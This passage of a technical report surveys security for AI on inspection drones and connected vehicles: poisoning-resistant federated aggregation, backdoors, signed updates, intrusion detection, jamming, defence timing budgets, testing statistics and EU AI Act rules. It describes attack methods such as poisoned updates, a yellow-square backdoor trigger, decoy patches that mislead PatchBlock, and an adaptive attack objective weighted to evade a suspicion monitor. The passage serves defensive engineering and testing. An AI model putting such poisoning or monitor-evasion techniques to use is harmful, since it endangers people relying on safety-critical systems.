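Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a calculation that a few extreme values can't shift far. The median of the ten numbers is still +1. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. Krum compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to its nearest neighbours, while Multi-Krum averages several such updates.

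The median fails once attackers make up half the clients, and attackers can also get around these methods by sending values close to honest ones. If honest updates range from 0.8 to 1.2, a client that always sends 0.8 barely stands out but still pulls the result down in every round.

Robust aggregation is harder when clients have different data. Suppose the nine drones that send +1 fly in summer, and the drone that sends −10 is honest and the only one to have seen ice on a cable. The median is still +1, as it would be if that drone were an attacker, so the fleet doesn't learn about ice.

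### CoEvolution's trusted test set

CoEvolution partners have tried judging updates by how well they work. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues give the server a small set of trusted, labelled images. The server measures the loss of each client's model on these images, sorts the models into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and averages only the low-loss group.

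The simulation had ten clients, five of them malicious. Some attackers trained on wrong labels, while others reversed the sign of their updates. The table shows average accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits) after the attacks began.

| Aggregation method | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, wrong labels | CIFAR-10, reversed updates | MNIST, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
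| Mean | 67.3% | 31.8% | 1.9% | 36.7% |
| Median | 66.4% | 33.2% | 2.3% | 41.3% |
| Krum | 60.3% | 60.2% | 59.2% | 48.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 66.6% | 65.1% | 65.5% | 49.8% |
| Clustering by loss | 67.0% | 64.9% | 65.5% | 98.4% |

Clustering did much better than Multi-Krum on MNIST but no better on CIFAR-10. Unlike Krum and Multi-Krum, it also does not need the number of malicious clients as an input. But testing with half the clients malicious makes the comparison with older methods unfair, because the median needs an honest majority and Krum's guarantee covers at most three attackers among ten clients.

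All ten clients also had similar data. *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up method meant for clients whose data differ. The server starts with the model that has the lowest loss and adds the next best to the average as long as the loss keeps falling. The results below are for small pictures of clothing, with three malicious clients out of ten. In the noise attack, malicious clients add random numbers to their updates.

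| Aggregation method | Mild differences, wrong labels | Mild differences, noise | Strong differences, wrong labels | Strong differences, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 81.5% | 28.9% | 63.6% | 17.2% |
| Median | 82.3% | 81.6% | 73.0% | 64.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 73.3% | 87.6% | 59.8% | 79.8% |
| FedGreed | 87.3% | 87.7% | 77.8% | 19.4% |

FedGreed did best in three of the four cases and almost completely failed in the fourth. If an honest client has seen only one or two kinds of clothing, its model does badly on the server's varied images, so a noisy model can score just as well. Kritharakis and colleagues call this a rare vulnerability, but when clients had strongly different data, noise reduced FedGreed's accuracy to below 20% in seven of nine tests. Data from a fleet spread across deserts, cities and mountains could easily differ that much.

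A backdoor might evade both methods. A malicious client could train its model to be accurate on ordinary images and to miss only pylons marked with a yellow square. If the server's trusted images contain no yellow squares, the model's loss on them stays low and the server accepts the model. Neither paper tests this attack or one in which several attackers coordinate their updates.

Both methods also depend on an honest server. *SwarmShield* proposes removing this single point of failure by having the devices compare parts of one another's models and decide which to trust.

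### Hiding updates from the server

Keeping the images on the drone doesn't make them completely private. Attackers can sometimes recover information about the training data from the updates, according to the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in *The UK-US blog series on privacy-preserving federated learning* (2023). GuardAI plans to combine two protections against this for connected vehicles.

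Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. If one client encrypts 3 and another encrypts 5, the server can produce an encrypted 8 without learning any of the three numbers. Someone other than the server must hold the decryption key. Partially homomorphic schemes support only one operation, such as addition, which is enough for averaging. Fully homomorphic schemes support any calculation but are much slower.

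Paillier, a common encryption scheme for adding numbers without decrypting them, typically turns each number into 512 bytes. Encrypting ten million weights separately would expand an update from 40 megabytes to 5.1 gigabytes and, at 10 milliseconds per encryption, take 28 hours. Packing 50 weights into each encrypted number cuts this to about 100 megabytes and 33 minutes. A drone could encrypt and send the update between flights, and the encryption adds no delay to inference.

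Differential privacy adds random noise so that the result reveals little about any one participant. Removing one participant's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.11, which is strong protection, while with ε = 3 it is 20. *Protecting trained models in privacy-preserving federated learning* (2024) explains that the noise reduces accuracy. If ten clients each add noise with a standard deviation of 1, their average has noise of about 0.32, a third of the true change of +1 in the earlier example. With 1,000 clients the noise is only 0.03, so small fleets lose more accuracy for the same protection.

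*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption for Cardiovascular Disease* (Sharma, Pajula and colleagues, 2026) applies both techniques to models of heart-disease risk. Savva and colleagues do not report the overhead or results of GuardAI's version.

Hiding the updates makes poisoning harder to detect. In the earlier example, the server would receive only the sum of the ten updates, −1. Without the individual updates, it couldn't take a median, test each client's model on trusted images, or distinguish one client sending −10 from all ten sending −0.1.

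Differential privacy can help a little, because it requires a limit on the size of each update. With a limit of 1, the attacker's −10 becomes −1 and the mean rises to +0.8. But if the updates are encrypted, the server can't apply the limit, and a malicious client can ignore it. Clients can supply a cryptographic proof that their hidden update is within the limit, but this takes more computation and still doesn't show that the update is honest. Another compromise is to decrypt totals for small groups. With two groups of five, the server would see +5 and −6 and could discard the second group, but it would also lose four honest updates.

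CoEvolution's plans show the same conflict. Its published defences require the server to examine every client's model, while P4L, which Makris and colleagues propose, encrypts updates and has no server. Nearby devices would average their updates directly, without an internet connection. The groups must not be too small, because the average can reveal a device's update even if the encryption is good. If two devices average their updates and get 0.6, the one that contributed 0.2 can calculate that the other contributed 1.0.

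### Where the data and the model came from

An attacker can also poison a model before it reaches the fleet. Suppose someone adds 200 photographs of pylons with yellow squares, labelled "sky", to a training set of 100,000. The model can learn to ignore any pylon with such a square but stay accurate on everything else, because the other 99.8% of the data are fine. A company can also inherit such a backdoor by starting from a compromised pretrained model. Some backdoors stay inactive until the model is converted to the device's format.

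A company may not know who trained the model it uses. Makris and colleagues describe a factory that downloads an application from an online marketplace. The application's vendor may have bought the AI component from a subcontractor, who may have started from someone else's model.

CoEvolution's bill of materials for AI models is meant to make this chain visible. Besides security tests and defences, it will list the training dataset, the model's owner and users, and the software libraries the model depends on. The project is considering two existing formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, which would make the bill of materials easier for companies to adopt.

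A bill of materials can help trace a poisoned dataset but can't show that it is poisoned. With federated learning, the list is also incomplete, because nobody can inspect training images that never leave the drones.

### What a signed update proves

Before a drone installs an update, it should check the manufacturer's digital signature. The manufacturer signs with a secret key, and the drone checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot create new signatures. If anyone changes a single bit of the update, the check fails.

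Old releases also have genuine signatures, so the drone blocks them using a version number that can only go up, which it keeps in protected storage. After installing version 12, it refuses version 11. If version 12 turns out to be faulty, the manufacturer has to reissue the old model as version 13.

The correct model can also fail if the rest of the device isn't set up for it. If a model expects brightness values from 0 to 1 and new camera software supplies values from 0 to 255, its answers may be useless. Oesch and colleagues therefore recommend a signed manifest for each device that covers the model, how its inputs are prepared, the software that runs it, the accelerator's settings and the allowed versions. Attestation can then check the device against its manifest.

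None of these checks can detect a backdoor in an official release. Oesch and colleagues consider test inputs with known answers the main defence. The operator sends these inputs from time to time and investigates any device that returns a wrong answer. If a defect affects 1% of images, 100 random test images will miss it 37% of the time and 300 will miss it 5% of the time. If a backdoor is triggered only by yellow squares, no number of test images will reveal it unless at least one contains a yellow square. A compromised device may also detect the test inputs and return the correct answers.

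Releasing an update to a few drones first limits the damage from ordinary mistakes. But if a fault appears on one flight in 100, a trial of 50 flights has only a 39% chance of revealing it. An attacker can also design a backdoor to stay inactive until the whole fleet has the update.

### Cutting off a stolen device

Each drone should have its own credentials and only the permissions it needs, and no drone should be able to sign updates for others. A thief who extracts one drone's key can then impersonate only that drone. At Verkada, by contrast, hackers used one support server to access many customers' cameras.

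Once the owner notices a theft, they can revoke the drone's credentials. The servers will then refuse its requests for updates and keys, and ignore its contributions to federated learning. Revocation can't recall copied weights. It also doesn't remove the drone's past influence on the shared model, so the owner has to go back to an earlier version and retrain to undo it.

Other drones may continue to trust the stolen one until they receive notice of the revocation. Credentials that expire after a day solve this problem, but a drone that works for a week in a remote valley would lose its access too. Oesch and colleagues say that owners need to decide in advance what a disconnected device may keep doing, and that how to restore trust after a compromise is an open research question.

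If an attacker steals the manufacturer's signing key, every drone will accept the attacker's updates as genuine. The manufacturer should therefore keep the key in dedicated hardware, away from the servers that distribute updates, and require more than one person to approve each release.

### Watching the network for attacks

In GuardAI's 5G use case, CERTH's intrusion detector looks for attacks in network traffic. It groups the packets exchanged between two addresses into flows and calculates more than 80 statistics per flow, such as duration, size and the gaps between packets. It uses separate models for different protocols, because normal web traffic looks different from a normal file transfer. The detector doesn't read the contents of packets, which saves computation. But a poisoned update is the same size as a clean one, so this kind of detector would probably miss it.

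Pikoulis and colleagues also use the attack generation engine to retrain the detector. The engine produces records of attacks that the detector has not seen, and they add these to the training data. They say this improves detection but give no detection or false-alarm rates.

Space Hellas is developing a separate detector that tracks changes over time in measurements from a 5G network. The measurements come from the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF), a standard part of 5G networks that collects them from the other parts. Pikoulis and colleagues compared three statistical methods with three machine-learning methods that need no labelled attacks. The results of all six varied more when attackers flooded the network with data than with signalling messages.

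The statistical methods have trouble with steady attacks. Suppose a cell normally carries 100 megabits a second and an attack raises this to 200. A Hampel filter that compares each minute with the median of the last 11 will flag the jump immediately. After six minutes, most of the 11 values come from the attack, so the median is 200 and the attack looks normal. Comparing traffic with a fixed baseline avoids this, but a busy evening could trigger a false alarm.

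### From generated attacks to real ones

These results are weak evidence of how well the detectors would work against real attackers. GuardAI uses the same engine to test the intrusion detector and to retrain it, so the detector might learn patterns specific to that engine, such as unusually regular gaps between packets. The methods in the NWDAF comparison avoid that problem because they learn only what normal traffic looks like. But normal traffic on a small test network is a poor guide to traffic on a city's network during a football match. The comparison also covered only denial-of-service attacks, which are conspicuous. An intruder who logs in to a drone maker's update server with a stolen password may not change the traffic enough to be noticed.

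A better test would leave out one type of attack during training and measure how often the detector catches it. Outsiders should then design further attacks without using the engine. The researchers also need weeks of ordinary traffic from a working network to count false alarms. At a million flows an hour, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false alarms an hour.

False alarms will matter more once the system responds automatically. GuardAI plans to choose countermeasures by weighing criteria such as effectiveness, response time and cost. If the network carries control signals for drones, physical safety must be one of them, because blocking a suspicious connection could cut off an operator mid-flight.

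### Jamming

A jammer drowns out a radio link with noise. It is more effective at close range, because the power of a signal falls with the square of the distance. A jammer 100 metres from a drone reaches it with 100 times the power of an equally strong transmitter 1 kilometre away. Encryption doesn't help, since jamming doesn't require reading the messages.

Frequency hopping makes jamming harder by changing channels in a pattern the attacker can't predict. If a jammer blocks 20 of 80 channels and the operator repeats a command on three random ones, the command gets through 98% of the time. The jammer can block all 80, but only by spreading its power more thinly. A directional antenna or a second link on a different frequency band also helps. GuardAI plans a defence for drone links, but Savva and colleagues don't describe how it works. A strong jammer nearby can still defeat all these measures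 and block updates and revocations, so the drone needs a safe fallback that works without a connection.

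## Combining the defences and testing the result

A drone that has lost its connection depends on the defences it carries. They all share one computer and one battery, and on the inspection drone together they have 33 milliseconds per frame. A defence that works well alone may leave no time for the others or weaken them.

### Fitting the defences into 33 milliseconds

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes its defence against adversarial patches as lightweight. The defence divides an image into small regions, finds those with the most unusual pixel statistics and simplifies them to weaken the patch. It was the fastest of the three defences timed in the paper, but on a Jetson Orin Nano it takes 0.32 seconds per image for a classifier and 1.38 seconds for an object detector.

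The table gives a per-frame budget for a system that combines PatchBlock with several GuardAI tools. The energy figures assume that the computer draws a constant 15 watts, or 0.5 joules per frame. The budget also assumes that each detector has ten million 8-bit weights. The other networks use 32-bit weights.

| Step | Time | Basis for the time | Energy | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and resize the image | 3 ms | Assumed | 0.05 J | None |
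| Obstacle detector | 20 ms | Assumed | 0.3 J | 10 MB |
| Network that fills in lidar data | 2.5 ms | Savva and colleagues, chip not named | 0.04 J | 0.8 MB |
| Braking monitor and range limits | 1 ms | Assumed | 0.02 J | Almost none |
| Second detector, for infrared | 20 ms | Assumed | 0.3 J | 10 MB |
| LightPure | 59 ms | Pikoulis and colleagues, chip not named | 0.9 J | Under 0.5% of the network it protects |
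| PatchBlock | 1,384 ms | Chattopadhyay and colleagues, Orin Nano | 21 J | None |
| Distilled VisionGuard | 3,146 ms | Pikoulis and colleagues, Xavier NX | 47 J | 81 MB |

Running every step in sequence would take 4.6 seconds, during which the drone flies 70 metres. Only the first four steps, which take 26.5 milliseconds in total, fit into every frame. They leave about 7 milliseconds for slow frames, but a hot processor running 25% slower would use up that margin.

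The infrared and camera detectors could alternate, but then each would check for obstacles only every 67 milliseconds, or once per metre of flight. The system has to leave out LightPure and can use VisionGuard only for tasks that aren't urgent.

Memory is a smaller problem, because a Xavier NX has at least 8 gigabytes. Energy also matters less than time. If the motors draw 300 watts, a second 15-watt computer shortens a 20-minute flight by about a minute, not counting the effect of its weight. For many drones, a second computer may be a better use of the battery than running another defence on the first.

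Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that PatchBlock runs on the main processor while the model runs on the graphics processor, so the two can work on different images at once. This increases throughput, the number of images processed per second. But the model still can't process an image until PatchBlock has finished with it, and that delay matters when a drone is about to hit a pylon and needs the result for the latest image.

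PatchBlock could instead run only when an attack is suspected, for example when the lidar measures a solid object where the camera's detector finds none. The drone would have to start braking without waiting for the result. By the time PatchBlock finished, the drone would have slowed from 15 to 8 m/s and flown 16 metres. The result could still help decide whether to resume the flight.

An attacker could also trigger the slow check repeatedly to keep the processor busy. Rossolini and colleagues warn that programs sharing a computer can delay one another unpredictably. Their laboratory built a drone tracking system that uses a hypervisor, a program that divides the hardware into isolated parts. The AI runs under Linux in one part and flight control under a real-time operating system in the other, so an attack on the AI software does not compromise flight control.

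### When one defence weakens another

Defences can conflict even if the device has time to run them all. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) identifies two causes. A later defence may remove a weakness that an earlier one relies on. For instance, a watermark based on secret images is a kind of backdoor, and adversarial training can suppress it. A later defence may also overwrite an earlier one's changes, much as retraining a compressed model on clean images can undo adversarial training.

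A simple rule is to combine defences that act at different stages, such as one that changes the training data and one that changes the finished model. Duddu and colleagues tested this rule on 30 previously unstudied combinations. Its balanced accuracy, which weights recognising good and bad combinations equally, was 36%, below the 50% expected by chance. Checking for the two causes of conflict raised balanced accuracy to 86%.

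That check is quick because it needs no new experiments, but the tests used fairly simple image classifiers for clothing and faces. They left out methods that clean the input, because earlier research had found that those methods weren't robust. The results therefore don't cover GuardAI's proposed sequence, which starts with cleaning the image. Pikoulis and colleagues would then combine colour and infrared images while comparing detection with segmentation, and switch on further checks when confidence crosses a threshold.

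Cleaning the image first could make the later checks less effective. If a purifier weakens the strong responses that SaliSAM detects but leaves enough of the patch to hide a pylon, SaliSAM may miss the patch. Finding out whether this happens requires testing each defence with and without the others.

Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of normal frames. If their errors are independent, together they catch 96% of attacks and flag about 2% of normal frames. If both miss the same attacks, the second detector adds no protection but can still add false alarms.

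### GuardAI's defence recommender

GuardAI's recommender will choose defences using a knowledge base that matches them to attacks. According to Savva and colleagues, each entry records the type of data, the limits on time and energy, and the operating conditions, such as whether the device moves and has a connection. An entry for a printed patch might specify colour images, limits of 33 milliseconds and 0.5 joules, and a fast drone with no connection.

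GuardAI will then simulate attacks and rank the defences under different limits. Suppose adversarial training stops 50% of patches with no extra delay, while PatchBlock stops 90% but takes 1.38 seconds. Adversarial training would rank first for avoiding obstacles, and PatchBlock for checking stored photographs.

The rankings will train a model that combines three methods. Collaborative filtering would suggest defences that worked in similar cases. Content-based reasoning would match a defence's properties to the device's needs. Reinforcement learning would try out choices and learn from a score that rewards good results. During operation, the system is meant to assess the current threat and the device's situation, then recommend a defence that balances robustness, efficiency and use of resources.

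So far, GuardAI has published this design but no test of the recommender. Pikoulis and colleagues describe related groundwork, including a simulator for attacks on cars and a sample dataset of altered lidar scans. They also plan common interfaces that will specify each tool's time and computing budget, which the recommender will need to compare the tools.

The recommender should first have to outperform a fixed set of rules. With a handful of defences and a 33-millisecond limit, an engineer can work out most of the choices in advance, and a short list of rules is much easier to check than a trained model.

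### Steering the choice

If a system chooses its defence according to the attack, the attacker can influence the choice. Suppose one defence stops 90% of noise attacks but only 10% of patch attacks, while another does the reverse. If the system identifies the attack correctly 95% of the time, it stops 86% of attacks. But if an attacker can make a patch attack look like noise, the system will always choose the wrong defence and stop only 10% of these attacks, whereas choosing at random would stop 50%.

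The attacker could also make the recommender choose a defence that is too slow or that shuts the device down at a critical moment. Someone who can edit the knowledge base could do this to the whole fleet.

Designers can limit the damage by keeping basic protections, such as the braking monitor, outside the recommender's control. The recommender should choose only from combinations that engineers have tested and that meet the deadline. That list has to be short, because six optional defences already give 64 combinations. Testers should also attack the recommender by trying to force each wrong choice.

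### Seven tests in order

The earlier tests take less work, and a failure in one can make the later results meaningless. A team that starts with flight tests may spend weeks measuring a model that differs from the one it will sell.

| Test | How it can go wrong | How the problem shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the final file on the target chip | The team tests a desktop version | The two versions label the same images differently |
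| 2. Measure accuracy and delay without an attack | The test is short and the chip stays cool | Frames take longer late in a real flight |
| 3. Run standard attacks | The attack has a bug or takes too few steps | Allowing larger changes does no more damage |
| 4. Run adaptive attacks | The attack ignores part of the defence | It does less damage than a standard attack |
| 5. Inject faults | The faults never reach the running model | Even thousands of flipped bits change nothing |
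| 6. Simulate the whole drone, including its controller | Images or delays are unrealistic | A recorded flight turns out differently in the simulator |
| 7. Test in the field | There are few trials, all in good weather | Later flights fail in ways the trials never did |

PatchBlock's timings show why the first two tests matter. With the same detector and test images, PatchBlock took 0.33 seconds on a laptop and 1.38 seconds on the Orin Nano.

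On one set of photographs of people, a patch cut the detector's score from 100% to 14.28%, and PatchBlock raised it to 92.86%. The two lower percentages match 2 out of 14 and 13 out of 14, so the test may have been very small.

Testers should use several kinds of standard attack and report the most damaging one. Duddu and colleagues did this by varying the error that the attack maximises, the starting point and the handling of randomness. Averaging the results would be misleading because a real attacker can choose whichever attack works best.

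### Attacking the defence as well as the model

An adaptive attack targets the complete system. For a drone with a purifier and a monitor, the attacker could look for a change δ that solves

maximise L(f(P(x + δ)), y) − λ × D(x + δ)

Here P is the purifier, f is the detector, L is the detector's error measured against the correct answer y, and D is the monitor's suspicion score. The number λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying unnoticed. Testers should try several values, because an attack with λ at zero does not account for the monitor, while one with a very large λ may avoid suspicion but fail to hide the pylon.

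Testers also need to work out what each defence relies on and try to break it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume an attacker who knows about PatchBlock, but they tested it with existing patch attacks not designed to evade it. PatchBlock simplifies a fixed share of the most unusual regions in each image. An attacker might therefore surround the real patch with decoys that look more unusual, so that PatchBlock simplifies those instead. PatchBlock could also alter a real pylon that stands out against an empty sky.

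The people who built a defence have little incentive to break it, so a separate team should design some of these attacks. The team needs the code, the model and a stated attacker budget. Oesch and colleagues add that researchers should report a defence's memory use, delay and energy use alongside the attack results.

### How many faults to inject

Testers inject a fault by flipping a random bit in the running model and checking whether the drone's answers become dangerous. To estimate the share of faults that do this, they need

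n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

trials, where p is the true share, e is the allowed error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Nobody knows p in advance, so testers use 0.5, which gives the largest n. For an error of one percentage point, n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² = 9,604. If each trial uses 100 images at 20 milliseconds each, the whole test takes about five hours.

A margin of error of one percentage point is too coarse for rare failures. If 1% of faults are dangerous, measuring that share to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 trials. Testers should search separately for the bits that do the most harm when flipped, because an attacker would choose those. In flight simulations, they should also delay frames, disconnect sensors and restart the accelerator, because a flipped bit is only one kind of hardware failure.

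### What zero failures can prove

If a drone fails on a given flight with probability p, the chance that it completes n independent flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, so after 300 flights without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

To show that fewer than one flight in a million ends in a collision, the manufacturer needs about three million flights without a collision. At 20 minutes each, that is a million hours, or 114 years for one drone flying without a break. A thousand drones flying eight hours a day would need about four months. A single collision would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million flights, and a major software update could mean starting again.

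The 36,000 frames of a 20-minute flight are far from independent, so counting frames instead of flights doesn't solve the problem. The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test, so three million flights past unpainted pylons would provide no evidence about flights past a pylon with an adversarial pattern.

Manufacturers therefore need other evidence too, such as a verified braking monitor. They can also learn more from each flight by recording how close the drone came to an obstacle. A hundred approaches to a foam pylon without a collision only show that the collision rate is below about 3%. But if the closest distance keeps shrinking as the wind rises, engineers can see the problem before a crash.

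### Why a wrong frame may not cause a crash

A detector's accuracy is a poor guide to safety because safety depends heavily on when the errors occur. Suppose one drone misses a pylon in every second frame. It detects the pylon at most one frame late, so it flies at most half a metre further before braking and can still stop in time. Another drone is right in 99.97% of the frames in a 20-minute flight, but its ten errors come in a row, starting at the last point from which it could stop in time. It flies five metres further before braking and hits the pylon at 5 m/s.

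*Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2022 thesis, found that a detector's precision under attack and the safety of the car were decoupled. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested well-known attacks that hide objects from a car's detector. None caused a collision or a traffic violation when the complete driving system was running. Attacks designed with the whole system in mind did significantly better, so the failure of the well-known attacks doesn't show that such cars are safe.

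Delays can be more dangerous than wrong labels. *SlowPerception* (2024) reports an attack that slows down a car's perception and caused collisions or stop-sign violations in an average of 97% of simulated tests. Two earlier attacks caused neither. The researchers measured the delays on real hardware and added them to the simulator; without them, the simulated car might have seemed safe. The tests used the fastest tracker the researchers had tried, which made the attack harder.

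The effect of an attack also depends on the type of error it causes. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) concludes that attacks aimed at a specific error are more effective than those that cause arbitrary ones. A drone can crash if an attack makes it mistake a pylon for open sky, whereas mistaking a branch for a bird may not affect its flight.

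Errors can also build up. *AD$^2$* (2026) studies driving systems in which one stage's errors affect the next, and notes that a car's actions change what its sensors record afterwards. A small steering error can leave the car at an angle that makes the next image harder to interpret. A test on recorded video misses this effect because the recording follows the original route regardless of the model's output.

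### From project metrics to safety evidence

GuardAI's planned drone tests use four metrics. These metrics are useful for comparing defences, but a safety case also has to connect them to possible harm.

| GuardAI's metric | What it leaves out | What a safety case needs |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to countermeasure | The time before detection | The longest time from the start of a failure to a safe state |
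| Share of attacks stopped | How strong the attacks were | Results for a stated attacker and budget, and the harm from attacks that succeed |
| False positives | What the drone does after an alarm | Unnecessary swerves and landings per flight hour |
| False negatives | Whether a missed attack was dangerous | How often the drone came too close to an obstacle, with and without an attack |

If the drone takes 150 milliseconds to detect an attack and 50 to respond, the first metric is 50 milliseconds, but the total is 200, which is too long for a drone that has to start braking within 167. GuardAI's 5G tests will also measure the delay between an attack and its detection. Its vehicle tests will use the mean time to detect an attack, which can be low even if a few detections are very slow.

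The share of attacks stopped is just as hard to interpret alone, because it doesn't show how harmful the remaining attacks are. If a defence stops 95 of 100 attacks, the other five might make the drone mislabel a distant tree or hide the pylon in front of it.

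## Meeting safety standards and the law

To show a regulator that a drone is safe enough to fly, the manufacturer needs a safety case as well as test results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

For the inspection drone, the top claim might be that it hits a power line on fewer than one flight in a million, in daylight and moderate wind. Engineers split this into smaller claims until a test or proof can support each one. For example, one claim might be that the lidar detects a cable from 25 metres, and another that the drone always brakes in time once it does. Engineers must also explain why the smaller claims together establish the top one. Reviewers then look for claims without enough support. For instance, VisionGuard's robust accuracy of 74% was measured on photographs of celebrities, so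 it can't support a claim about pylons.

### Software without a specification

Most software safety standards assume that engineers write down what a program should do and then check the code against that description. This works for the drone's braking monitor. If the rule is to brake at 24 metres, a tester can try 23.9 and 24.1 metres and confirm that the program responds correctly each time.

Nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a pylon, so developers train a network instead. The training images serve as the specification, but they never cover every situation. Test coverage also becomes much less informative. The strictest software level in aviation requires tests that exercise every decision in the code, but a neural network runs almost the same instructions on every image, so a single photograph could achieve nearly full coverage. Retraining changes millions of weights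 at once, and engineers can't easily tell which earlier test results still hold.

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building safety cases around machine learning. Developers justify in turn the model's safety requirements, data, training, tests and integration into the wider system. This exposes gaps in the argument, but AMLAS doesn't set the thresholds a model must meet.

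### What Article 15 requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. The manufacturer must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 15 does not require the manufacturer to declare its accuracy under attack.

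The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may involve backups or fail-safe plans. If it keeps learning after release, developers have to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. It also needs security measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control, "where appropriate", five problems: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws.

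Engineers and lawyers use some of the same words differently. Savva and colleagues define robustness as resistance to adversarial manipulation, while Article 15 treats such manipulation as a cybersecurity problem and discusses robustness in connection with errors and faults. A manufacturer could therefore submit a good robustness result as evidence for the wrong legal requirement.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2024) compares the law with machine-learning research and finds shortcomings in the law's provisions. The paper's 2025 version notes that a model's outputs can change unexpectedly because of its inputs, its training data or the model itself, with or without an attacker. No single score covers all of these. The hardest word in Article 15 for developers is "appropriate", because the article gives no figure for any attack or fault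 and only tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

### Which devices the rules cover, and when

AI in a regulated product is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if an outside body must assess the product. A safety component is meant to prevent harm, or could endanger people or property if it failed. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* illustrates these conditions with examples. Lane assistance counts as a safety component even if the carmaker sells it as a convenience, because unexpected steering could cause a crash. Software that decides where a farm drone sprays chemicals can also count, but software on the drone that forecasts crop yields does not.

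Annex III of the Act also lists sensitive uses, including safety components in electricity supply and critical digital infrastructure. GuardAI's 5G intrusion detector would probably not qualify, because the Act's introductory text excludes components that serve only cybersecurity.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those rules were due to apply. Lawmakers blamed late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

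| System | Source of its AI requirements | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI that protects an electricity grid | AI Act directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Heart monitor that needs outside assessment | AI Act directly, checked with the medical-device rules | 2 August 2028 |
| Camera that stops a factory robot near people | Machinery law, which the Commission must amend | 2 August 2028 |
| Car | Vehicle-approval law | No fixed date |
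| Inspection drone | Aviation law | No fixed date |

Article 15 does not apply directly to two of GuardAI's three use cases. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists motor vehicles and unmanned aircraft in Section B, whose products the Act leaves almost entirely to sector laws. When the Commission writes new aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account but need not copy them. A drone maker can use Article 15 as a guide to future aviation rules, but meeting it won't by itself get the drone approved.

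Even where the Act applies directly, it exempts older designs until the manufacturer changes them significantly. If a company sells one unit of a heart monitor before August 2028, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements. The exemption could discourage the company from replacing a weak neural network with a hardened one, if the replacement counts as a significant change.

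### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of most products that contain software or connect to a network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main duties, including secure design and security updates, apply from 11 December 2027. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first supporting standard, which sets out general principles, appeared on 18 November 2026. More than 30 other standards are in preparation.

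A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act can also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, but only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers those requirements. A manufacturer that encrypts updates therefore still has to address adversarial examples.

The shortcut doesn't apply to heart monitors or cars, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and motor vehicles, which have their own security rules. The Act also excludes drones with an aviation certificate, but many smaller drones don't need one, so they must comply with it.

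### Standards that could define "appropriate"

A standard is harmonised once the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Some manufacturers can also avoid an outside assessment, but only if they apply harmonised standards, or equivalent Commission specifications, that cover all the Act's technical requirements.

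Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Official Journal listed EN 18286, a standard on quality management for high-risk AI. Quality management helps a company work carefully, but it does not show that a particular model can withstand an attack.

The cybersecurity standard is more relevant to a hardened drone. CEN-CENELEC's draft *prEN 18282* (May 2026) covers the five problems named in Article 15 and has sections on adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. DIN, the German standards body, says the standard is meant to provide objective criteria for whether a security measure is adequate. Savva and colleagues tested VisionGuard with an adaptive attack, but Lee and Kim found that similar purifiers did much worse against a stronger one. Whether such a defense is judged adequate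 will therefore depend largely on which attacks the final criteria require.

The public enquiry on the draft standard prEN 18282 ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that lets AI standards skip the final vote after a positive enquiry. The committee then deals with any comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 follows this route, manufacturers will get it sooner, but a weakness found during the enquiry could remain in the first edition.

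Acceptance criteria effectively determine how much risk the public has to accept, so the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) is relevant to safety as well as good administration.

### GuardAI's standards review

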